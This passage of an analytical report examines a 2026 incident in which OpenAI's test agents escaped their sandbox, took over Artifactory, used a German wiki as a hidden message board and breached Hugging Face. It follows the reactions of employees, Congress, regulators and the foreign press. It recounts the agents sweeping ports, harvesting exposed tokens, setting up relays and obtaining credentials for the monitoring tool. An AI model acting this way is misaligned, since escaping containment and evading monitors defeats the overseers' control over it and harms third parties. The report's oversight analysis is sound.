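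Koch and his co-authors argued that under voluntary rules a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Their weaker example is that OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. By its own account, OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, so the delay shows poor monitoring more than concealment. Their stronger example is that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about an incident involving a German-language wiki, until outside investigators found it. Koch and his co-authors also noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said he wanted to prevent a race towards AI that nobody can monitor. Two days later the company released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's own assessment found harder to monitor.

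A defender of self-governance could point out that no regulator made OpenAI publish its August review, stop training twice or cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Huang had similarly defended AI companies in general before the Times report appeared. By Marcus's account, Huang said he knew these companies and they would not ship a model if there was a problem. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so Huang has a large financial interest in people trusting them, but the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports his claim.

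Huang's assurance would not have helped Hugging Face, because the breach happened during a test. A company can be strict about what it releases and still do damage while deciding. But Purser's conclusion covers the whole industry, and the two employees' experience is evidence about only one company. Supporting that conclusion also requires evidence about the other companies, or an argument that competition pushes all of them the same way. Rules from outside would also have to be well designed, since a regulator who relied on OpenAI's public reports in the spring of 2026 would have known nothing about the emails.

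### Robinson's essay

On October 3, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, published an essay in The Atlantic called *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He based his argument on his three and a half years at the company, the Hugging Face breach and the later discoveries about OpenAI's agents. He was not responding to the Times report. Robinson had helped draft the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

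Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He called it trial and error. He accepted that OpenAI had thrived on it, but wrote that by its nature it "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that the failures were getting bigger as the models became more powerful.

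The claim about periodic failures is nearly true by definition, since a company that learns from its failures must have some. Learning this way is tolerable when failures are small and reversible, such as a bad chatbot answer, after which the developer can correct the filter and apologise. But if each new generation of models fails half as often and does three times as much damage per failure, total damage rises by half with each generation, even though the company is getting better at preventing failures. And if a failure cannot be reversed, the company may never get to apply what it learned.

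The known incidents have not become steadily worse, though the record is short. The September escape did much less harm than the July breach. The way the July breach happened better supports Robinson's claim that the failures are growing, because weaker models would probably not have found an unknown flaw to escape through.

The July breach also happened during private testing, before any deployment, which makes his argument stronger. Iterative deployment assumes that a company can test a model safely in private and that the risk begins when the public gets it.

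Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or airports, with "layers of redundancy" and slow, thorough planning, so that an occasional human mistake would not lead to disaster. He wrote that he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience keeping aircraft safe, running reactors without a meltdown or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. OpenAI may employ such people, but Robinson was in charge of its safety reports and would probably have met them.

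Redundancy works best when the layers fail independently. In July the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so they might have been able to defeat both the barrier and the monitoring. Aircraft and reactors are easier to protect in this respect because they do not search for gaps in their own safeguards. Aviation also learned a good deal from investigating crashes, so its safety record comes partly from trial and error.

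Robinson seems to have recognised that borrowing from older industries would not be enough. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a long Chinese account of the essay, he also proposed that companies develop a new science for ensuring that models choose safe actions even when nobody is watching, and that they do this before building much stronger systems. He thought the industry's current measures of how well models match human values were coarse.

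新智元 mixes Robinson's text with its own dramatic commentary, so its details need some caution. It reports that after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, a monitor raised an alarm about another escape, but the system did not shut the model down, and the training run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If this is accurate, OpenAI missed its own 30-minute deadline about a month after announcing it.

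Robinson also had support from a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. 新智元 reports that he quoted Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee on September 9. Christiano had written that the rapid acceleration of AI carried a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. OpenAI partly agreed with Robinson, who thought the industry could already no longer scale responsibly at maximum speed. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) reports that on September 16 the company said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

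He considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture. But he wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy sprinting that they "seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the company, a view close to Purser's. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, has also complained that AI companies put speed ahead of security.

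### OpenAI's reply to Robinson, and other doubts

Pusateri replied that OpenAI was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He said the changes under way included stronger security in testing environments, more work with outside evaluators and real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

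Pusateri's reply has some merit, since OpenAI had done both of the things he mentioned within the previous ten days. But both training pauses came after agents had escaped, which is the approach Robinson was criticising. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better answer to Robinson, because OpenAI found the problem and acted before the release. Pusateri's list consists mostly of improved safeguards. Bot Mutiny does not quote any response from him to Robinson's complaints that staff had no time to think and that the company lacked people from industries with long experience of safety.

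Other people doubted Robinson's motives. An article about his resignation letter on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 quoted a social media user who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. A commenter on the forum Hacker News joked that Robinson had made enough money from AI to speak freely about it now. Robinson acknowledged in the essay that he had hired a public relations firm, but wrote that the decision to speak was his alone.

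It seems reasonable to ask for disclosure of shareholdings, but it would not settle much here. A former employee who still holds OpenAI stock stands to lose money by damaging the company's reputation, and the argument about trial and error does not depend on Robinson's finances. J. Nathan Matias (2026), who knows Robinson, described him as principled and pragmatic, and wrote that people should take notice if even he has given up on fixing a problem from within. Matias is a friend, but his account makes the cynical explanation a little less likely.

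爱范儿 raised a more substantial objection. Its writer was tired of open letters from worried people leaving AI companies and wanted real evidence that AI development has to slow down. The objection is valid against much of what the critics said, since Krueger's lack of surprise, Marcus's anger and Robinson's impressions of the culture are all opinions, however well informed. It applies less to the two employees in the Times report, who put their concerns in writing months before the breach, so they could not have been relying on hindsight. OpenAI could publish the emails if it thinks the Times described them unfairly.

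## What lawmakers and regulators did

On August 10, seven weeks before the Times report, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House members sent Altman a letter with 23 questions about the Hugging Face breach (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In the sixth, they asked whether "internal or external actors" had warned OpenAI that it was at risk of such an incident and, if so, what the company had done about it and why that had not been enough.

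OpenAI therefore had an opportunity to disclose the two employees' emails itself. Its August 31 reply did not mention any such warnings, according to a later letter from House Democrats. The employees' complaint about monitoring was relevant to at least two questions in the August letter: how OpenAI had monitored the agents, and whether models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI might say that the complaint was not a warning of "such an incident", the subject of the sixth question. Whether that is fair depends on what the emails said.

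### Congress before the Times report

Casar wrote again on September 2, calling OpenAI's reply "insufficient" and listing nine questions it had left unanswered, such as how often its models had reached the internet without permission (Casar, 2026). The question about warnings was not on the list, so he evidently did not consider it one of the main gaps. He did ask for full answers to the August letter, which included that question, by September 15.

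He also objected to the limits on the outside review by METR and Redwood. The investigators had six days of supervised access, did not see everything the models had written, and could study only the period from June 26 to July 13. That period excluded both the months in which the two employees must have sent their emails and May 26, when, according to Casar, agents first got past OpenAI's barrier to the internet.

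The following week, the press revealed that OpenAI's agents had also used the German-language wiki as a message board. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representative Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat who had signed the August letter, complained that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and Casar asked about similar cases. Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November.

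The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. A simpler explanation is that European law probably required the report and no American law did. That supports Bores's larger argument for mandatory reporting more than it supports his suspicion.

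Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman on September 9. Citing an earlier Times story, Blumenthal (2026) complained that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit" and given METR and Redwood data on only one week. The dates Casar gave imply that the data covered two and a half weeks. In either case, the reviewers could not have examined how executives handled a warning in the spring.

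Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to a plane crash investigation in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage. That seems a little harsh, since the company did not have to invite anyone. Krueger told Nolan, more convincingly, that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access and have to consider how hard they can press without losing it. Such a review can still reveal a good deal about what the models did, but it is badly suited to judging the executives who granted the access.

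Blumenthal asked seven sets of questions, with answers due on September 24. In one he quoted an OpenAI staff member who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". In another he asked when the Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. He did not ask whether the committee had heard about any warnings before the breaches, since nobody had yet reported any.

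He also used the letter to promote a bill that he and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had introduced the year before. According to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, 2026), the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of advanced systems to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying them. The department would also collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. If the requirement applies only to systems that developers plan to deploy, it would not have covered the research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to deploy it.

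Hawley opened his own inquiry at the same time. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 10 that the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which he chairs, was investigating OpenAI's handling of the breach. Hawley called it "reckless" that the company had not done more once its researchers knew agents had gone rogue. He gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions and produce a wide range of documents, including some on OpenAI's internal policies and procedures. As a Republican chairman in a Republican Senate, he had more leverage than Casar and Ryan, who were in the minority and could only request information.

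In response to the senators, OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company had already investigated and had published a detailed report on what happened and how it was strengthening its practices, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and Casar agreed to sponsor the House version.

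### The White House commitment

On September 29, the day of the Times report, the heads of several American technology companies signed a voluntary commitment on frontier AI models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, calls it, in rough translation, "White House Superintelligence Agreement: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibility", and lists Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia among the companies.

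Under the agreement, every company that trains or deploys frontier models needs sound internal processes and controls to keep the technology working towards its intended goals. American media pointed out that the agreement is not legally binding. The timing looks like a coincidence, since companies and governments rarely draft such a document in a day.

The commitment would probably have made little difference to the two employees. OpenAI already had internal channels, a board committee and a written Preparedness Framework when they sent their emails. The employees complained that executives had heard a concern and done nothing about it, and a promise to have processes does little to fix that. Koch and his co-authors made a similar objection two weeks later when they attacked the White House's reliance on self-policing.

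### Congress after the report

Hawley's deadline fell two days after the Times report. It is unclear what OpenAI gave him or how far his inquiry has progressed. Ryan could not have kept his promise yet, because the House elected in November does not meet until January 2027.

Few members of Congress seem to have commented on the report itself. The main exception is an October 29 letter from Casar and 19 other House Democrats, which *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes in some detail. The Democrats cited the Times's account of the two employees' warning and the executives' reply that the tests had to move fast. They pointed out that OpenAI's August 31 answer had mentioned neither the warning nor the reply.

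OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, who say it punished them for being outspoken, prompted the letter. The members asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due on November 13. It is unclear whether OpenAI has answered them.

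The members of Congress also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. But OpenAI had announced six days earlier that training had resumed, so they seem to have been asking it to continue a pause that had largely ended. Their request still makes sense as a demand to stop again, but it shows how hard it is for Congress to supervise a company through letters when the company can change course between them.

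### What SB 53 gives employees who raise concerns

The House Democrats wanted a promise that would go further than California law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the state's AI safety law, in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state (Fortune, 2025). It also forbids them to retaliate against certain employees who report a danger.

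The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that as a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. A complaint about poor monitoring might not meet that standard by itself. It would have a better chance if the employee reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking its own published framework, because that would violate the law.

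SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Emails to top executives could therefore qualify, but conversations with a newspaper or an outside safety group do not. The House Democrats' request would therefore add to what SB 53 provides.

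However, the two employees in the Times report said that OpenAI had ignored them, not that it had punished them, and SB 53 does much less about ignored warnings. It requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The internal channels Pusateri pointed to are therefore partly a legal obligation. But the employees sent emails, and the quarterly rule applies to reports made through the anonymous channel. If they had used that channel after January, OpenAI's directors should have learned of the complaint within about three months.

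### Calvin's argument about the restructuring

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the attorneys general of California and Delaware have reason to ask whether OpenAI has kept its promises to them, whether or not its Safety and Security Committee knew about the warnings. He reasoned that if executives didn't tell the committee, it couldn't do the job OpenAI had promised it would do, and that if the committee did know, it failed to use its power to require changes.

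Calvin is an opponent of OpenAI. His group, Encode, worked on SB 53, which he says OpenAI tried to weaken, and it supported some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against the company. But the promises are public, so anyone can check Calvin's argument against them.

OpenAI made them in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and agreed not to object on conditions set out in California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Four of them bear on Calvin's argument:

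- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders".
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It oversees safety and security practices in the development of models as well as their deployment, and has an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions in this area.
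- Its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the corporation's board, but may attend that board's meetings and receives the safety and security information that the board gets.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release to go ahead.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, considers the first of these the most important concession OpenAI made. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, obtained similar terms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), they included advance notice of significant governance changes and, within a year, at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on the corporation's board.

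The terms cover testing, since they refer to development, and they were almost certainly in force when the employees wrote. But the case for a breach is weaker than Calvin's dilemma suggests. The memorandum does not expressly oblige executives to pass on staff complaints to the committee. Kolter receives what the corporation's board receives, so if executives told neither, OpenAI may have kept to the wording while leaving the committee unable to oversee much. That would be a serious flaw in the arrangement and a good reason for Bonta to ask for stronger terms, though not necessarily a violation.

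If the committee did know, it could have looked into the complaint and concluded in good faith that the monitoring was adequate, which would be a mistake but not a broken promise. It could also have asked for improvements that executives were slow to make, a possibility Calvin's two options leave out. Directors would clearly have broken the promise if they had left the monitoring unchanged to protect revenue. The executives' reply about releasing models on time comes close to that reasoning, but the mission-only rule applies to directors, and nobody has shown that a director gave the reply.

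*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreement, points out that all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Christiano, also sit on the corporation's board. Christiano joined in September, and when the employees sent their emails, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also have a duty to the corporation.

### What the attorneys general have done

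Bonta has acted against OpenAI, though apparently not on the basis of Calvin's argument. His office served a subpoena on the company on September 29 or 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The subpoena was part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach that he had announced in August, before the Times report. On September 30 he said that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has issued subpoenas and demanded testimony in a separate inquiry.

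In mid-November Bonta sued both the Foundation and the corporation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that endangers or harms the community at large. Its cover does not list the restructuring agreement among the legal grounds, although the state filed in the San Francisco court that the agreement names for disputes. It is unclear whether Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has acted.

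The state's account of OpenAI is close to that of the two employees. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, that it broke its own internal policies, and that the breach was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. One allegation does not fit the company's August review. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In the review, OpenAI wrote that it had made the connection itself and then told Hugging Face.

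Bonta also wrote that OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is compatible with the lower figure in the Times report, which covered only intrusions and attempted intrusions.

In the complaint, Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". If that is a complete description, OpenAI has not given California any internal emails, including the two employees' warnings and any replies from the executives. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get them. Its lawyers can request the emails in discovery, when each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. They can also request any record of whether the Safety and Security Committee saw the emails.

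## How the press outside the United States told the story

The emails have not been published, so everyone depends on the Times's description of them, and many readers abroad got that description second-hand. News agencies, newspapers and technology sites retold the article within about a day. Their versions differed most on a short passage near the top, which describes the employees' warning, the executives' reply and the absence of new protocols afterwards. Small changes to that passage matter because most of the case against the executives rests on it.

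Two Turkish news outlets framed the story very differently. The state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, published *OpenAI çalışanlarının güvenlik konusunda yöneticileri uyardığı ancak dikkate alınmadığı iddiası* on the day of the Times report. The last word of the title, *iddiası*, marks the whole story as an allegation. The next morning, the daily newspaper Sabah published *Hız uğruna güvenlikten ödün verildi* (2026) on its technology pages. Its title means roughly that OpenAI gave up some *güvenlik*, which can be safety or security, for the sake of speed, and does not mark this as an allegation.

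The Spanish-language service of the Russian state broadcaster ran RT en Español's *Dos empleados de OpenAI alertaron de graves fallas de seguridad* (2026). In South Korea, 이 (2026), in *NYT “오픈AI가 가장 심각”…직원이 AI 보안문제 경고했지만 묵살?*, retold the story for the business daily Herald Economy, with credit to the Yonhap news agency. With the two long Chinese accounts, the passage comes out in English roughly like this:

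| Account | The warning | The executives' reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing | Tests had to move as quickly as possible so that models came out on time | No additional security protocols, according to the two employees |
| Anadolu Ajansı | The same | The same, given as an instruction | No additional protocols, according to the two employees |
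| Sabah | No proper oversight during performance and safety tests | Tests had to finish quickly so that the model came out on the planned date | Executives refused any additional measure |
| RT en Español | Models lacked proper monitoring, and the employees tried to slow the process | Tests had to continue at top speed to keep to the schedule | Executives decided against any additional protection, as the employees "confirmed" |
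| 이 | No proper monitoring to measure the technology and ensure safety | The same as in the Times | Executives reportedly pushed ahead with the release without additional protocols |
| 凤凰网 | Poor monitoring left OpenAI unable to assess its models or secure them | The same as in the Times | No additional measures, according to the employees |
| 杨 | Poor monitoring of tests that were meant to assess and protect the model | The same as in the Times | No additional controls, according to the employees |

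### What the rewording changed

Anadolu Ajansı stayed closer to the Times than Sabah did. It kept the attribution of the last claim to the two employees, and its changes mostly softened the original. For example, it wrote that OpenAI had not given security enough priority, while the Times wrote that the company "did not prioritize security". The cautious headline fits the claim about protocols, which rests on the employees' word, better than it fits the warning, because the reporters had seen the emails.

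Sabah's "refused" changes the meaning significantly, because it suggests that someone proposed a particular measure and executives turned it down. The Times did not report that, and executives can ignore a complaint without refusing anything. The difference would matter a good deal in the kind of lawsuit that Marcus imagined. 이 made a similar change when it wrote that the executives pushed ahead with a release. The Times reported that they insisted on going ahead with tests because of the release date.

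RT said the employees tried to slow or stop the process (the Spanish verb *frenar* can mean either), while the Times said they were worried about monitoring. RT's version makes the conversation more coherent, because "We have to move quickly" is a more natural answer to a request for a delay than to a complaint that nobody is watching the tests properly. But the change looks like embellishment, since RT shows no sign of having had a source for the emails other than the Times, though the employees may have asked for a delay.

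RT en Español was also the harshest of these accounts in its other details. It called the executives' conduct negligence and wrote that OpenAI's systems had "directly" attacked the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Departments of Education and Commerce, as well as Hugging Face. That is too strong for the commission at least, where by OpenAI's account the agents only reposted public information. RT also turned the Times's description of who handles security at OpenAI into an accusation that Brockman and Altman had left vital areas unprotected. Russian politics may not fully explain this harshness, since Marcus, an American, was about as harsh on the same day.

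Sabah did not name the victim, Hugging Face, and wrongly called it a rival AI company. "Rival" suggests an attack on a competitor, but the agents were trying to get the answers to a test.

### From a complaint to a prediction

Several accounts made the employees sound more prescient than the Times did. After reporting the warning and the reply, 杨 wrote that the models *guozhen* ("sure enough") broke out of the test environment, where the Times wrote only "later". 凤凰网 also used "later" in its text, but its page title for search engines described the employees as warning that the models would go out of control.

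Zazoom's *OpenAI il New York Times rivela gli allarmi ignorati* (2026), a page from an Italian news aggregator, makes the most serious error of this kind. Its summary says OpenAI was warned about a possible cyberattack on Hugging Face, but nothing in the Times report suggests that anyone foresaw one. Below the summary is an extract from the newspaper La Notizia, which does not make this mistake. La Notizia put the central claim in the conditional, *avrebbe ignorato*, a form Italian journalists use for what they have not confirmed themselves, but it changed the two employees to "several".

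Sabah wrote that later events had shown how justified the warnings were. That is fair as far as the monitoring goes, since OpenAI has conceded it had gaps, but the emails, as the Times described them, contained no prediction of an attack.

Techblog, a Greek technology site, linked the warnings to the escape even more closely. Its article *OpenAI: Υπάλληλοι προειδοποίησαν για το AI μήνες πριν ξεφύγει* (2026) reports that employees asked in writing for more oversight of the tests of OpenAI's newest model, months before "the model" escaped. The Times wrote of models in the plural and did not identify them. Techblog's version strengthens the case against the executives, apparently only by changing the plural to a singular.

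Techblog's Greek account may not be based on the English report. It resembles 杨's Chinese account in several places where both differ from 凤凰网's. Both report "more than ten" incidents, where 凤凰网 reports "about 12", and both say that OpenAI internally classed the models' behaviour as worrying. Both also say that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI had cancelled it, as an earlier Techblog headline correctly said. 杨 credits the Chinese site IT Home, and Techblog's account may derive from the same Chinese text, so the agreement between the two is weak evidence of what the Times wrote.

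Translations differed on the ambiguous phrase about gauging the technology and securing the models. Anadolu, Sabah, Techblog and 杨 took it to describe the tests, while RT, 이 and 凤凰网 made it part of the complaint. Leaving out Techblog, that is three against three. A majority would not have shown which reading was right, since the translators had only the same sentence to go on, but the split suggests that the ambiguity is real and that the Times should have written the sentence more clearly.

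### One word for safety and security

Writing in English, the Times reporters could use "safety" and "security" for different things. In the opening paragraphs of their report, as Business Standard reprinted them, "safety" appears only once, in reference to the global debate that followed the attack. The reporters use "security" for everything about OpenAI's own conduct.

Many languages cannot easily distinguish safety from security. Turkish *güvenlik*, Spanish *seguridad*, Italian *sicurezza*, Greek *asfaleia* and Chinese *anquan* each cover both. A Turkish reader who sees *güvenlik* in Sabah's headline, followed by a question about how OpenAI's AI got out of control, will probably think first of dangerous AI. The English headline, about a company not doing enough about security, could also be about passwords.

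The ambiguity matters little for the employees' complaint, because monitoring a test serves both safety and security, but it obscures more in the rest of the article. 凤凰网 added a subheading of its own, *bu zhongshi anquan*, meaning that OpenAI does not take *anquan* seriously. Beneath it are the complaint about testing and the researchers' discovery that they could read employees' messages. An English reader can see that the second is a matter of computer security, but a Chinese reader has to work this out from words such as "vulnerability" and "chat records". Most would do so, though not those who read only the subheadings.

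Writers can distinguish safety from security by adding a word. Turkish, Chinese and Spanish all have ordinary terms for cybersecurity, and 杨 added "AI" to indicate safety. 凤凰网 has OpenAI's spokesman, Pusateri, saying that the company is committed to *anquan*, while 杨 has him say "AI *anquan*". The sentence is clearer with the addition, but 杨 had to decide which meaning Pusateri intended.

Korean, like English, has two words: *boan* for security and *anjeon* for safety. 이 generally kept them apart, and opened by distinguishing the safety of OpenAI's models from the security of its internal infrastructure. The employees' warning and the missing protocols are both about *boan*, but the phrase "to secure the models" is translated with *anjeon*. That is a reasonable translation, since securing a model under test includes stopping it from doing harm. Part of the difficulty lies in the English,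 because the Times reporters used the verb "secure" and a translator had to guess which sense they meant.

### Who included OpenAI's side

Outlets also differed in how much of the context that helps OpenAI they included. The most important parts were Pusateri's reply and the article's statement that Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed escapes of their own.

凤凰网 and 杨, whose accounts follow the whole article, carried OpenAI's reply and the other companies' escapes in full or nearly so. 이 included both in a short account and put OpenAI's reply in bold above the text, but was easier on the other companies. 이's headline says the Times judged OpenAI "the most serious" case, and the text presents this as a direct quotation. In 凤凰网's fuller version, the reporters wrote that OpenAI had the most known cases of worrying behaviour and that experts found some of them the most disturbing. That is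 close to 이's wording, but it allows for the possibility that OpenAI has simply disclosed more. Techblog also included the other companies' escapes.

Sabah left out the other companies and quoted part of the reply. In its version, OpenAI recognises "in light of these events" that it must respond faster. Neither Chinese account of the statement includes that phrase. If Pusateri had said it, the admission would be more pointed because it would connect OpenAI's slowness with particular failures, but Sabah probably added it to lead into its next paragraph.

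Anadolu's web story mentions neither the other companies nor OpenAI's reply about the warning. This may not have been the agency's choice, as it notes on the page that its website carries summaries of longer stories sent to subscribers. The story does include details from OpenAI's August review that the Times passage lacks. The review calls the research prototype that led the attack Internal Model 1. One agent found 14 credentials that could give access to Hugging Face and shared them with other agents. Anadolu's Turkish readers therefore learned more than most about how the attack worked.

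Reprints in English could be one-sided too. The extract in India's Business Standard ends with the researchers' complaint that OpenAI had at first disregarded them, and omits OpenAI's response. But the newspaper used the employees' worry about monitoring as its subheading, so readers see the narrowest and best-supported claim first.

In Singapore, The Straits Times kept the original headline and used the executives' reply as the caption to the main photograph. It placed a summary, labelled as AI-generated, above the article. The summary included OpenAI's statement that it was committed to safety, but also stated that the company ignored the employees' concerns "to meet release deadlines". The New York Times reported that executives ignored the warning and that they talked about the schedule. The summary presented the schedule as the reason they ignored the warning, much as Sabah's headline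 did.

### Speed against safety

The idea that OpenAI gave up safety for speed also appeared in the United States, where Marcus subtitled his September 29 post "They raced ahead, anyway". It has a fair basis in the article, since the only answer the executives reportedly gave was about getting models out on time. That made it a reasonable choice for a headline with room for only one idea.

But the phrase implies that executives knowingly chose speed over safety. OpenAI says it misjudged where the danger was and monitored other work instead. Both could be true, because people in a hurry are more likely to accept a convenient judgement about risk. The Times's reporting fits a deliberate trade, but it also fits executives who thought the tests were safe enough and wanted to get on with them.

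The phrase also implies that safety measures would have taken extra time. Slowing the tests would have, by definition, but better monitoring mainly requires computing power. Although a shortage of computing power can also delay research, an executive who declines to pay for monitoring is saving money as much as time.

이's account puts the hurry in a commercial context by going straight on to a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It adds that Altman had put off a stock market listing until at least next year, saying he wanted to concentrate on concerns about AI safety. The fundraising report dates from September, so it can't explain a reply that executives gave in the spring or earlier.

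Sabah goes furthest in its headline, which pairs the question of how the AI got out of control with the sacrifice of safety, and so implies that haste caused the breach. None of the foreign accounts added evidence about how OpenAI ran its tests, which would be needed to determine whether haste was the cause.

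## Whether warnings from inside OpenAI are heard

OpenAI says that it has internal channels and takes every concern seriously. The two employees in the Times report say that it ignored concerns or dealt with them too slowly. These statements only partly conflict, because a company can let staff raise concerns and still not act on them. A warning can fail because nobody with authority receives it, or because the person who receives it decides not to act. The employees accuse executives of receiving a warning and setting it aside. Much of the other evidence is about information that didn't reach people senior enough, or about warnings on different subjects.

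### The signals before the breach

The best-documented evidence is the timetable in OpenAI's August review. In the earliest escape attempt it describes, on May 8, an agent with no internet access tried and failed to get out through Artifactory, the software package service. Agents first succeeded on May 26. Within two and a half hours, agents on an unrelated job had set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service, using access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online.

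OpenAI wrote that around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents on the internet without permission. This is the only early signal in the review that came from people rather than an automated alert. OpenAI does not say whom the team told, if anyone, so somebody may have ignored a warning from the team, or the team may never have given one.

The signals of June 27 and July 5 came from software. The June alert was about a port sweep, in which a program tries one network connection after another to find any that respond. The on-call staff let the test continue, evidently missing that agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory the evening before. Over the next week the agents used those credentials to install scripts that let them run their own commands.

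Late on July 4, the agents' activity became so heavy that Artifactory stopped working. Responders discovered the takeover the next day while restoring the service. The outage apparently prompted the thorough investigation that the June alert had not.

OpenAI responded much more seriously in July, but the response didn't last. Agents got back onto the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8, when it was still the afternoon of July 7 in San Francisco, the day OpenAI had restarted the tests.

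In June, OpenAI's staff noticed an alert from a monitoring tool but underestimated it. Their response is weak evidence of how executives handle emailed warnings from employees. An alert is about one event and goes to people whose job is to respond, so somebody has to make a decision. When an employee complains that the company monitors its tests poorly, the complaint is about a whole practice. Nobody is on call for it, and an executive can reply without deciding anything. The June response does show that staff were reluctant to stop a test, which makes it easier to believe that executives were too.

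The review also shows how poorly information was shared within OpenAI. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own agents until July 20, although some staff had seen agents on the internet about seven weeks earlier.

OpenAI has since promised a procedure for such cases that will set out which kinds of misbehaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may pause or end a test. If OpenAI still had to clarify who could stop a test, the on-call staff in June may have had little guidance. The new procedure covers misbehaviour that a monitor or an employee detects, so it should help a team like the one in May. It would help the two employees less, because they were complaining about what OpenAI might be failing to detect.

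According to Constantin, OpenAI said at the end of October that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the events. But the June 27 alert came two weeks before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, so OpenAI already had enough time to stop the test.

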